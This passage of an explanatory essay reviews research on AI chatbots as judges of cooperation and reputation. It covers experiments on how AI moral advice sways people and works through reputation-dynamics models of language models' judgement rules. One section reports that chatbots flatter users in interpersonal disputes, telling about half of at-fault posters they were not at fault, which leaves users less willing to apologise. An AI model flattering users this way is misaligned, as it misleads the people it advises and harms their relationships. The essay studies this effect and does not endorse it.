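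If judgements of cooperation work the same way, a minority of people in a community with an AI judge would apply its rule almost completely, while most would keep their own. The minority might be larger with a free chatbot, because the verdict in this experiment cost a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

### Advice about right and wrong

Whether someone was right to refuse a request is a moral question, unlike whether they are lying, which is a question of fact. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) was one of the first tests of moral advice. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, the researchers repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes said yes and sometimes no. They kept three answers on each side and used them a week later in an online experiment about a runaway trolley. According to Leib,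 Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, most people whose advice favoured the sacrifice agreed with the advice, and only a minority of those whose advice opposed it disagreed.

People followed the advice even though the same system gave the opposite advice to others. Some models approve about half the time when someone refuses a bad person, so two onlookers who describe the same refusal in slightly different words might get different verdicts, and both might accept them.

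Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, extended the test in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did. People who worried more about being wrong were easier to influence, but trust in AI made no difference. The advice had little influence on decisions based on negative emotions. This may limit its effect on reputations, because people are often angry with those they condemn.

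The main evidence that people resist AI judgements comes from Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*. They collected yes-or-no answers, with reasons, to 60 scenarios from people and from models of the GPT-3.5 family. 230 raters each read about 45 answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written them, and said whether they agreed. Raters agreed less with the answers they attributed to AI, by 0.67 standard deviations for everyday questions without moral stakes, 0.31 for moral dilemmas with indirect harm, and 0.50 for dilemmas in which someone must harm another person directly.

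The AI label may not have caused the disagreement, because the raters chose the labels themselves. Someone who disliked an answer may have decided for that reason that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues suggest something similar, that raters who agreed with an answer may have credited it to a human to avoid siding with a machine. In the dilemmas about direct harm, the same raters actually preferred the answers that AI had written.

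Aharoni and Fernandes (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, also found that people who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. If people resist the AI label more than the content, they should be most guarded when they ask a chatbot directly. They would be less guarded if a colleague passed on the chatbot's opinion of Ana as the colleague's own, because they wouldn't know it came from an AI.

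### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People tend to withhold judgement when someone refuses to help a person with a bad reputation. An AI judge would change their behaviour most if it led them to pass judgement in these cases. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives some reason to expect that it would. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

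The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Accepting its advice was a mistake, though relying on a model that is usually right could be sensible. In the first four experiments participants could ask for the advice, and in the fifth it appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, the researchers also paid some participants $0.10 for a correct answer and took $0.10 for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing.

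| Experiment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: automatic advice, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: automatic advice, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

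The advice also made people more confident and less accurate. Where no money was at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5 per cent to 9.2 per cent, while average confidence in the second experiment rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Some participants must have given wrong answers where they would have been right without the advice. In the third experiment, putting money at stake helped a little, reducing requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raising correct answers from 11 to 16 per cent.

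Marcoccia and colleagues expect the same effect wherever an AI readily gives a fluent answer, but they tested only questions about films. A participant who can't remember a detail from a film lacks a fact, which the model appears to supply. The people who rated justified defection as neither good nor bad, however, had already read the whole story, so their neutral rating may have been their considered opinion rather than a sign that they lacked an answer.

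Another difference is that a wrong verdict on Ana may deprive her of help she needs, while a wrong answer about a turtle hurts nobody else. This may be why automatic advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in the film experiment, but most judges in the study by von Schenk and colleagues seem to have ignored a verdict they hadn't requested when following it would have meant accusing a stranger. The comparison is rough because those judges could not abstain.

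Another difference suggests that AI advice has more influence on moral questions. Film questions have correct answers, so a researcher can make people more careful by rewarding accuracy. Nobody can reward Carla in the same way for a correct opinion of Ana, and she may never learn that the advice was poor. On the other hand, Step 3.5 Flash gave an answer, whereas some of the models that Pires and colleagues tested declined to judge. A chatbot that replies "it depends" leaves people free to withhold judgement too.

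### Advice to the person whose conduct is in question

Ana may well consult a chatbot herself, before she refuses Ben or after he complains. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but on average the models told posters they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

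Cheng and colleagues then tested how such flattery affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read a reply to an imaginary dispute, and in another, 800 discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half the replies and half the chatbots affirmed what the person had done, and the rest did not. After the live chat, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other participants did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for the imaginary dispute, at 2.04 and 1.45 points. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

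This is strong evidence that a chatbot can change how people judge their own refusals. It is weaker evidence of an effect on onlookers, who have no pride to protect. If Ana and Ben each ask a flattering chatbot about their quarrel, both may become more confident that the other is at fault. The same model would then have produced two opposing verdicts on the same act, which can't happen in a population where everyone adopts one rule.

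Advice to Ana can also affect what others think of her. Leib and colleagues let people pay to punish real participants who had acted selfishly after receiving advice from an AI, advice from a human, or no advice. People punished participants less if they had been advised to be selfish, and more if they had been advised to be generous, than if they had received no advice. They held someone who had followed selfish AI advice more responsible than someone who had followed the same advice from a human, but punished the two equally. People might therefore be more lenient with Ana if she says a chatbot told her to refuse, and about as lenient as if a friend had told her.

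### Changes that last

Advice can change a community's standards only if its effect outlasts the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated wrongdoing by others, such as a manager who promotes an underperforming relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each participant then discussed four cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view when it was below 5.

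Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings targeted for leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and were 6.81 at the follow-up. The ratings targeted for strictness, which came from only 26 people, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and were 4.67 at the follow-up. The changes between the conversation and the follow-up were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time.

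The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate a second time. The control cases can't fully rule out this drift as the explanation, because their average was already close to the middle, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that do. However, participants rated the same cases each time, so they may have changed their minds about one manager without changing the standard they would apply to the next. Cooperation also depends on how people react to a bad reputation, and the effects on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoer were small and inconsistent.

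AI influence seems less stable when people play repeatedly. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) put 1,283 people into small groups that had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. AI assistants that encouraged cooperation, using arguments tailored to how much each player cared about others, raised contributions at first, but the effect faded after a few rounds. Assistants that offered excuses for being selfish had a larger and more lasting effect. The players only decided how much to give and did not judge anyone. If judgements follow the same pattern, an AI judge that excuses refusals to help may change people's standards more than one that praises helping.

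### Knowing that others use AI

AI can also affect cooperation without judging anyone, if people behave differently when they know others use it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested this with groups of four. Each member had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each member. A contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 in total but left the contributor 0.6 worse off.

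The comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. The 81 who knew that the ban covered everyone contributed 9.53 tokens on average. The 80 who knew that some of the others might use AI contributed 7.39, which is 22 per cent less. (The paper gives 29 per cent because it divides by the lower number.) The p-value was .042, apparently from a one-sided test, so the evidence is fairly weak. In a second game, everyone's earnings from the joint project depended on the member who worked least. Effort there also fell, from 12.62 to 10.40 hours out of 20, although Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that it would rise.

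In the first game, participants expected slightly smaller contributions when others might use AI, but not significantly so. Their estimate of what others would consider an appropriate contribution fell clearly, from 8.64 to 6.61 tokens. They also felt less close to their group members. The possibility of AI use therefore seems to have weakened the perceived standard more than the expected behaviour, which is a concern for a mechanism that depends on shared standards.

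Their suspicion was partly reasonable. When the researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the first game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything 54 times and nothing 43 times. But some participants may have contributed less because it seemed unfair that they were under a ban that didn't apply to everyone in their group. A similar ban on calculators might have had the same effect.

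*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a larger study led by Fabian Dvorak and published in *PNAS Nexus*. More than 3,000 people played five two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes made one player's decision. People trusted and cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding, because they expected it to be selfish. But it usually chose generously, and the losses came from the humans' distrust, except in a game that required matching a partner's choice. When people were unsure whether they faced a human or ChatGPT, they behaved as they would with a human.

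That last finding is hard to reconcile with Atella-Suri and Kube's result, since their participants were also unsure. Atella-Suri and Kube also describe a study by Shen and colleagues (2025) in which people saw partners with AI assistance as less warm but did not cooperate significantly less overall. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) likewise found that cooperation depended on how the group behaved and not on whether a partner was labelled as an AI, at least when feedback was anonymous and covered the group as a whole. The evidence for a harmful effect is therefore much stronger when people know that an AI is making the decision than when they only suspect that someone has consulted one.

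This creates a difficulty for rules that require companies to disclose the use of AI, such as those in the European Union's AI Act. Disclosure may make people more cautious about accepting an AI system's verdict on someone, but Dvorak's results suggest that it can also make them less willing to cooperate with whoever relies on the system.

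## How much cooperation follows when everyone uses one AI judge and one shared record?

Pires and colleagues assume that everyone uses the AI judge and one shared record, although the experiments on advice suggest that most people would keep their own rule. This case is the simplest to calculate, and it shows how a judgement rule affects a community when everyone follows it.

The cooperation index is the long-run probability that a random interaction is a donation. With 100 players, b = 5 and c = 1, the index is about 0.96 under stern judging, 0.75 under simple standing, 0.51 under image scoring and 0.24 under shunning. The differences come entirely from how the community judges donors who meet someone with a bad reputation.

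### From verdicts to reputations

The model first adjusts the rule for errors. P_GC is the probability that a donor who means to help a good recipient ends up with a good reputation, and P_GD is the same probability for a donor who refuses one. If 1 in 100 intended donations fails and 1 in 100 verdicts is wrong, then

P_GC = 0.9702 d_GC + 0.0098 d_GD + 0.01

P_GD = 0.98 d_GD + 0.01

P_GC depends partly on d_GD because a donor whose help never arrives looks like one who refused. P_BC and P_BD follow the same pattern for bad recipients. Under stern judging the four values are 0.9802, 0.01, 0.0198 and 0.99. (The 2025 preprint by Pires and colleagues misprints stern judging as (1, 0, 0, 0), which is shunning. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2026 has the correct (1, 0, 0, 1).)

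These probabilities aren't enough to work out how many people have a good reputation, because a donor's verdict depends on whom she meets. In the model, reputations change much faster than strategies, so they settle before anyone changes strategy. If r_s is the share of players with strategy s who have a good reputation, and g_s is the chance that the next verdict on a player with that strategy is good, then r_s changes at the rate g_s − r_s and stops changing when the two are equal.

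Suppose everyone is a discriminator and a share r of the population is good. A donor meets a good recipient with probability r and means to help, and otherwise meets a bad one and refuses. Reputations therefore settle where

r = r P_GC + (1 − r) P_BD

or r = P_BD / (1 − P_GC + P_BD). Under stern judging and simple standing this gives 0.99/1.0098, or about 0.98. Under image scoring and shunning, P_BD is only 0.01, and r is 0.01/0.0298, or about 0.34.

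The figure is low because bad reputations spread from one discriminator to the next. If everyone starts out good and receives one verdict per round, image scoring leaves about 83 per cent in good standing after ten rounds and 48 per cent after fifty, even though nobody intends to refuse a good person. Under stern judging or simple standing, nearly everyone who loses good standing in one round regains it in the next.

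### From reputations to strategies

A player's payoff is b times the probability of receiving help minus c times the probability of giving it. Under stern judging, each player in a population of discriminators earns 0.99 × (5 × 0.98 − 0.98), or 3.88. A lone defector is in good standing 3 per cent of the time and earns 0.14.

Players then compare payoffs and copy one another. Pires and colleagues use the Fermi rule, under which a player copies another with probability

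1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more the other player's strategy earns and β sets how strongly payoffs influence the choice. With β = 1, as in their main results, the lone defector would copy a discriminator with a probability of 98 per cent, and a discriminator would copy the defector with a probability of 2 per cent. If the two strategies earned the same, the probability would be 50 per cent either way. In 1 per cent of updates the player ignores payoffs and adopts one of the other strategies at random.

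A hundred players can divide themselves among three strategies in 5,151 ways. For each of these states, the equations give the probability that the next update moves one player from any strategy to another. The population is therefore a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. In the long run, it spends a fixed fraction of its time in each state, regardless of where it started. The cooperation index is the average donation rate over all 5,151 states, weighted by those fractions.

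A population of discriminators donates in 97 per cent of interactions under simple standing, the same rate as under stern judging. Simple standing's lower index of 0.75 mostly reflects the time the population spends overrun by defectors, so it need not mean that people in a community help three times out of four.

### Why stern judging beats simple standing

Unconditional cooperators allow defectors to spread, so it matters how well a single unconditional cooperator does among discriminators. The middle two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's equations, and the last column gives the published index.

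| Rule | Discriminators in good standing | Lone cooperator's payoff, compared with discriminators | Cooperation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 98% | 0.11 lower | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | 98% | 0.02 lower | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | 34% | 2.53 higher | 0.51 |
| Shunning | 34% | 0.66 lower | 0.24 |

Under simple standing, helping Ben and refusing him are equally good for Ana's reputation. An unconditional cooperator loses only what she gives up to help bad people, which is very little because just 2 per cent of people are bad. Under stern judging, each time she helps a bad person she also damages her reputation, and then loses help worth 5.

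A difference of 0.02 barely affects whom people copy. Under simple standing, when a discriminator and an unconditional cooperator compare payoffs, the discriminator copies the cooperator with a probability of 49.5 per cent, and the cooperator copies the discriminator with a probability of 50.5 per cent. Under stern judging the probabilities are 47 and 53 per cent. The gap compounds over many updates. Defectors start to gain once about 80 of the 100 players are unconditional cooperators. If we ignore further random switches, the chance that copying spreads unconditional cooperation from one player to that many is about 1 in 190 under simple standing and less than 1 in 70,000 under stern judging. New unconditional cooperators keep appearing, so under simple standing it soon spreads that far.

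*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) attributed the rule's success to its lack of ambiguity, with "implacable punishment" offset by quick forgiveness. In every situation the rule judges exactly one of the two acts, cooperating or defecting, to be good, so the act a discriminator would choose anyway is always the one that helps her reputation.

The equations also explain the other two rules. Let s be the share of discriminators in the population and r the share of all players in good standing. With shared reputations and 1 per cent errors, the payoff differences simplify to

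discriminator − defector = 0.99 r × [0.9702 b s (d_GC − d_GD) − c]

discriminator − unconditional cooperator = 0.99 (1 − r) × [c − 0.9702 b s (d_BC − d_BD)]

For all four rules, d_GC − d_GD is 1, so discriminators earn more than defectors whenever they make up at least 21 per cent of the population, or 52 per cent if b = 2. The rules differ in d_BC − d_BD, the reputation a donor gains by helping a bad person instead of refusing. It is −1 under stern judging, 0 under simple standing and shunning, and 1 under image scoring.

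With a value of 1, discriminators earn less than unconditional cooperators when they make up more than 21 per cent of the population, and less than defectors when they make up less than that, so they can never be the most successful strategy. Their share drifts down while most people cooperate. Defectors then take over, and cooperation returns only when chance makes discriminators common again. An index near one half fits a population that alternates between cooperation and defection in this way.

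Under shunning, by contrast, discriminators are secure against unconditional cooperators, who earn 0.66 less, but two-thirds of discriminators are in bad standing and refuse to help each other. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017) found the same pattern in simulations of players on a network, where shunning could take over the whole population and still produce only intermediate cooperation.

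*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021) describes a broad consensus that stern judging produces the most cooperation when reputations are shared, with simple standing close behind and neither shunning nor image scoring generally able to exceed 50 per cent cooperation. That consensus concerns a public institution with a single member, and one AI judge is effectively such an institution. Studies disagree about whether shunning or image scoring performs worse. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (2016), the source of the cooperation index, ranks image scoring below shunning except in very small populations, while Pires and colleagues rank it well above.

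### Where the language models fall

For the many language models between image scoring and simple standing, the index runs from about 0.5 to 0.75. Within most families, models drift towards simple standing, so cooperation rises. Only Llama 3.3 70B, the one model near stern judging, reached the top of the range.

Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro also led to high cooperation, although neither follows a recognisable rule when the recipient is bad. The difference d_BC − d_BD helps explain this. At b = 5, discriminators never earn less than unconditional cooperators if the difference is below about 0.21. It is −0.08 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.22 for Grok 2, compared with 0.82 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgments are close to image scoring and lead to only moderate cooperation. A judge can be inconsistent in how it rates both helping and refusing bad people and still support cooperation, as long as it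 doesn't favour helping by much.

Gemma 2 27B fits the same explanation. Its rule mixes shunning and image scoring, the two rules with the lowest scores, yet it produced more cooperation than DeepSeek V3, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its difference is 0.45, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the other three.

GPT-4o produced little cooperation, even though its verdicts on donors who meet bad people are fairly close to those of simple standing. Pires and colleagues say this is because it approved of refusing to help good recipients in about 20 per cent of stories. Among discriminators, a lone defector would be in good standing 22 per cent of the time under GPT-4o's rule, compared with 3 per cent under exact simple standing.

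Even so, that defector would earn only 1.07 against the discriminators' 3.86, so he cannot invade directly. But the leniency raises the share of discriminators needed to earn more than defectors from 21 to 26 per cent of the population. A population that is losing discriminators therefore slides into defection sooner, and once there, more discriminators must come together by chance before copying favours them. GPT-4o also excuses only 69 per cent of justified refusals, so unconditional cooperators earn slightly more than discriminators when discriminators exceed two-thirds of the population. Selection then reduces the share of discriminators, who keep defectors in check.

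Other pairs of models support this explanation. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judge dealings with bad people similarly but produce very different levels of cooperation. Phi-4 approved of refusing a good person in 3 per cent of stories, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 25 per cent. Llama 2 13B is closer to simple standing than GPT-3.5 Turbo is, but it produced less cooperation. It approved of refusing a good person in 16 per cent of stories, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2 7B, the extreme case, approved of 85 per cent of such refusals. Under that judge, discriminators would earn less than defectors at b = 5 even if nearly everyone were a discriminator, and Pires and colleagues found no cooperation.

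This shifts a developer's main concern to the entries for good recipients. Nearly all the models agree that refusing a good person is *usually* bad, but that agreement is not enough.

Pires and colleagues also varied the other settings for four of the models. More errors and more random switching reduced cooperation under all four. Larger populations increased cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2 but reduced it under GPT-4o, and stronger selection increased it only under Llama 3.3 70B. One plausible reason is that Llama's rule rewards discriminators, so cooperation benefits when payoffs count for more. A population under GPT-4o's rule may instead rely on chance to escape defection, and chance matters less in a large population.

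### If people adopt only part of the rule

The simplest way to include partial adoption is a weighted average. Suppose the shared record takes a fraction w of its verdicts from people who follow the AI and the rest from people who apply their own rule. Then

d = (1 − w) d_human + w d_AI

This example uses d_human = (1, 0, 1, 0.5), which represents people who approve of all help and are split on justified defection, much as people's ratings suggest. It sets the weight w to 0.24 because unrequested verdicts in the lie-detection experiment moved accusations about a quarter as far as full adoption would have. Neither value was measured in people using an AI judge in a donation game.

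In a population without defectors, discriminators judged under the human rule alone earn more than unconditional cooperators only while their share is below 41 per cent, so it tends towards that level. If the AI is Llama 3.3 70B, the averaged rule is roughly (1, 0.005, 0.82, 0.58), and this level rises to 84 per cent. At w = 0.28, discriminators would earn at least as much as unconditional cooperators at any share. If the AI is Phi-3.5 Mini, which almost never excuses a refusal, the level falls to 34 per cent, closer to the 21 per cent below which defectors gain.

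On these assumptions, an AI judge that a quarter of people follow could have much more than a quarter of its full effect, for better or worse, because small changes in d_BC − d_BD can decide which of two strategies with nearly equal earnings does better. The average applies only if everyone accepts whichever verdict enters the record. If the AI's followers and everyone else keep separate opinions of Ana, there is no single r to calculate, and the results can be very different.

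People may choose a judging rule based on its payoffs. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) let players move between two groups, each with its own rule and its own shared opinions, depending on which group had higher payoffs. Stern judging competed best and could take over even when it started with a minority of players. But people choosing a chatbot probably don't know how well its other users cooperate, so a better rule may not attract users in the same way.

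### Groups and the tipping point

Many requests for help are made to groups, as when neighbours are asked to pay into a fund for a shared roof. Each payment helps everyone under the roof, including anyone who never pays. In the three-player pot game of Wei and colleagues, the 128 most robust pairs of a judgement rule and a strategy follow the maxim "all good, help; one bad, halt".

The maxim fixes five of the twelve verdicts that a rule for three players must specify. The other seven can go either way, so 2⁷ = 128 rules fit the maxim. These seven include how to judge a good player whose partners are both bad. The rule must be strict when only one partner is bad, because that case decides whether defectors spread. If 2 per cent of people are bad, a player has exactly one bad partner in about 4 per cent of groups and two in only 0.04 per cent. A rule that excused withholding only when both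 partners were bad would almost never stop a defector.

The drawback is that a good player loses out whenever the third member of the group is bad. This loss is small while bad reputations are rare. When the pot was multiplied by a factor of R = 2 and error rates were 2 per cent, the successful pairs still earned over 91 per cent of what a group without errors would earn.

Errors also determine how productive the pot must be. To first order, defectors cannot invade if

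R > 1 + (2/3) μ_G + k (μ_e + μ_B)

where μ_G is the rate of mistaken good verdicts, μ_B the rate of mistaken bad verdicts and μ_e the rate of failed contributions. The constant k is 2, 4/3, 2/3 or 0, depending on the pair. With all the error rates at 2 per cent, the most vulnerable pairs need R above about 1.09 and the most robust only about 1.01. This agrees with the exact search, in which just 24 pairs survived at R = 1.02. Wei and colleagues found the same principle with four players, where it covers 2,048 pairs.

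Even stable pairs do not always recover. In 12 of the 128, good reputations collapse if the share of people who have them falls below a tipping point. In the strictest of these, someone with a bad reputation can earn a good one only by contributing when both partners have good reputations. That chance arises in 81 per cent of groups if 90 per cent of people have good reputations, but in only 1 per cent of groups if 10 per cent do, and people then lose good reputations faster than others regain them. In the donation game, someone with a bad reputation needs to meet only one person with a good reputation to get the chance to recover.

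The collapse also requires mistaken bad verdicts to be much more common than mistaken good ones. Wei and colleagues demonstrated it with mistaken bad verdicts at 5 per cent and mistaken good ones at 0.01 per cent, a ratio of 500. When they varied the ratio for one set of these rules, the tipping point disappeared once mistaken bad verdicts were no more than about 20 times as common as mistaken good ones. Occasional mistaken good verdicts allow cooperation to start in a community with few good reputations.

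A platform that fears missing a fraudster may tune its AI record keeper to accept many false alarms in order to avoid a few false clearances, and this imbalance makes collapse possible. The false summary about MacIsaac was a false alarm. But a high ratio of false alarms to false clearances doesn't produce a tipping point by itself, since 116 of the 128 pairs have none. A platform can avoid the problem by making sure that people with bad reputations can realistically regain good ones.

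### What the model assumes about people

Besides full adoption, the main results assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, whereas most people deal repeatedly with a few neighbours and colleagues. In the 2017 study of regular networks, stern judging and simple standing again promoted cooperation best, which suggests that they would still rank highest under these conditions. They also needed a smaller benefit b when each player had fewer neighbours. Image scoring also did better on sparse networks and could not survive on very dense ones. Random mixing therefore probably makes cooperation harder to achieve than it is in a small community, though people who meet repeatedly can also rely on their own memories and may ignore the record.

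The assumption that reputations take only two values is harder to assess. Under it, each new verdict replaces everything the record held before. Ana can lose a good reputation through one error and recover it with one good deed, and a defector can gain one by helping once. A platform that stores an average over many acts would reduce the effect of single mistakes, but it would also let people keep a good reputation for longer after they stop helping. Researchers have studied intermediate cases, such as the three levels in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (2021), but the index values for language models all assume two.

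Limiting players to three strategies leaves out a fourth that the same notation allows, which is to help only people with a bad reputation. A lone player who did this among discriminators would almost always be judged bad and earn next to nothing. Under stern judging, however, a whole population of such players would cooperate almost perfectly. Helping a bad person counts as bad under that rule, so nearly everyone would be labeled bad and would therefore receive help. The labels "good" and "bad" have changed places, so Wei and colleagues count each pair of strategy and judging rule and its mirror image only once. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) confirms that the leading eight, which include stern judging and simple standing, resist invasion, so their success does not depend on leaving this strategy out.

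A more worrying omission is players who lie to the judge. Under stern judging and simple standing, someone who refuses to help a good person can escape blame by persuading the AI that the person was bad. In the 100-player example, a defector among discriminators would have to lie successfully in nearly 80 per cent of cases to earn more than they do. If many players lied with less success, the effect on the record would resemble that of GPT-4o's leniency, which was enough to hold cooperation down. This lie would not work under image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation.

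Finally, the errors in the model fall on people at random. Under stern judging, a discriminator, like everyone else, is in bad standing about 2 per cent of the time. An AI judge that confuses two people with the same surname, or judges donors partly by their names, repeatedly misjudges the same people. The cooperation index could stay near 0.96 while 2 people in 100 received almost no help, because it averages over all interactions and so does not show whether everyone is occasionally refused help or a few people almost always are.

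## What happens when people hold private opinions instead of a shared record?

Suppose people hold private opinions of each other, and Ana refuses to help Ben because she thinks he is bad. Carla sees the refusal but thinks Ben is good. Under stern judging, Ana considers her refusal right and Carla considers it wrong, although both apply the same rule and Carla saw exactly what Ana did. With a shared record, they couldn't disagree about Ben because both would see the same entry for him.

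When Ana later needs help, Carla refuses. Dan shares Ana's low opinion of Ben, so he still thinks well of Ana and condemns Carla for turning her away. The disagreement about Ben has spread to Ana and Carla, and each new refusal can add another person. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that people who disagree about someone also interpret all of that person's later actions differently.

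In what Pires and Santos call the punishment dilemma, cooperation lasts only if discriminators refuse to help defectors, but an observer who doesn't share the donor's opinion of the recipient mistakes a justified refusal for an unjustified one and punishes it. The council that cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert could have been misjudged in the same way, because anyone who knew MacIsaac would have thought the decision unfair, while anyone who had read the false summary would have approved of it.

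### How disagreement enters the calculation

Whether an observer approves of a discriminator depends on what each of them thinks of the recipient. If everyone is a discriminator and a randomly chosen person thinks well of another with probability r, there are three probabilities to keep track of:

- q_g = r², that donor and observer both think the recipient good
- q_b = (1 − r)², that both think the recipient bad
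- q_d = r(1 − r), that they disagree in one particular direction, for example that the donor thinks the recipient bad and the observer thinks him good

Disagreement in the other direction is equally likely, so the total chance of disagreement is 2q_d. In a mixed population, Pires and colleagues average these terms over the strategies. They treat any two people's opinions of a player as independent, which is a simplification.

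A discriminator who thinks the recipient bad refuses. If the observer thinks the recipient good, the chance of a good verdict is P_GD, the error-adjusted probability for refusing a good person. In the opposite case the donor helps someone the observer thinks bad, and the chance is P_BC. Reputations therefore settle where

r = q_g P_GC + q_d (P_GD + P_BC) + q_b P_BD

For stern judging with 1 per cent errors, this becomes

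r = 0.9802 r² + 0.0298 r(1 − r) + 0.99 (1 − r)²

and the only solution between 0 and 1 is exactly 0.5. The table gives the same calculation for all four rules. The figures are arithmetic from the published equations, not results that Pires and colleagues report.

| Rule | Discriminators held good, shared | Discriminators held good, private | Lone defector held good, private | Lone unconditional cooperator held good, private |
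|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 98% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 98% | 88% | 13% | 98% |
| Image scoring | 34% | 34% | 1% | 98% |
| Shunning | 34% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Private opinions harm stern judging most because, errors aside, an observer approves of a discriminator exactly when the two agree about the recipient. If they disagree, the discriminator has either refused someone the observer considers good or helped someone the observer considers bad, and stern judging counts both as bad. Once half of all opinions are good, the two agree only half the time, so the observer approves half the time and opinions stay random.

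If everyone starts with a good reputation and receives one verdict per round, the share regarded as good falls quickly, to 94 per cent after two rounds, 77 per cent after four and 50 per cent after seven. A defector then has the same reputation as everyone else and saves the cost of helping. With b = 5 and c = 1, he earns 2.48 while the discriminators around him earn 1.98.

Image scoring is unaffected because observers judge a donor without considering their own opinion of the recipient. Ana refused to help Ben, so Carla and Dan both think she is bad, whatever they think of him. Under shunning, a donor is judged good only if both the donor and the observer think the recipient is good. Each bad verdict makes this rarer, until almost nobody is considered good.

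Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, reached a similar result without assuming independent opinions. They simulated 90 players and recorded what every player thought of every other. Players saw 90 per cent of interactions and misread 5 per cent of those they saw. After two million interactions, players who used stern judging had effectively random opinions of everyone.

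Hilbe and colleagues also worked out what happens when everyone in a population thinks well of everyone else, one player forms a mistaken opinion, and no further errors occur. Under some of the leading eight rules the population always recovers, but under others players can end up permanently thinking each other bad. Stern judging was one of the two rules under which recovery was least likely, and when the population did recover, it took among the longest.

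### Why the ranking of the language models reverses

With shared reputations, Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation of the models tested because its rule is close to stern judging. With private reputations, Pires and colleagues found that Llama's rule produced almost no cooperation, the least of any model they compared. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose rule is close to image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both settings.

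The equations show why. With private reputations and 1 per cent errors, the difference between a discriminator's chance of being held good and a defector's is

0.9702 × [q_g (d_GC − d_GD) + q_d (d_BC − d_BD)]

The second term vanishes when reputations are shared, because q_d is then zero. When reputations are private, d_BC − d_BD determines whether disagreement helps or harms discriminators. Under stern judging, where d_BC − d_BD is −1, the whole difference disappears once q_d equals q_g. A low value of d_BC − d_BD helps discriminators when the record is shared, because it stops unconditional cooperators from displacing them, but it makes defectors hard to recognise when opinions are private.

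For Llama 3.3 70B the value is −0.56. In a population of discriminators with a shared record, its rule would leave the discriminators in good standing 98 per cent of the time and a lone defector 5 per cent. With private opinions the figures would be 53 and 40 per cent. Discriminators would still earn slightly more than the defector (2.11 against 1.97), but a lone unconditional cooperator would earn 2.24. Unconditional cooperators would therefore spread, and defectors could then spread too. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the value is 0.82, and the figures would change much less, from 88 to 64 per cent for discriminators and from 3 to 6 per cent for a lone defector.

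Other models fit the pattern. Phi-3.5 Mini, the closest to pure image scoring, produced nearly the same cooperation with shared and private reputations. Cooperation also stayed at moderate levels with Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemini 1.5 Pro did well with shared reputations, but its cooperation almost disappeared with private ones.

The drift towards simple standing raises cooperation when the community shares one record, but Pires and colleagues point out that it lowers cooperation when people keep their own opinions. Neither kind of model is therefore better for cooperation in both cases.

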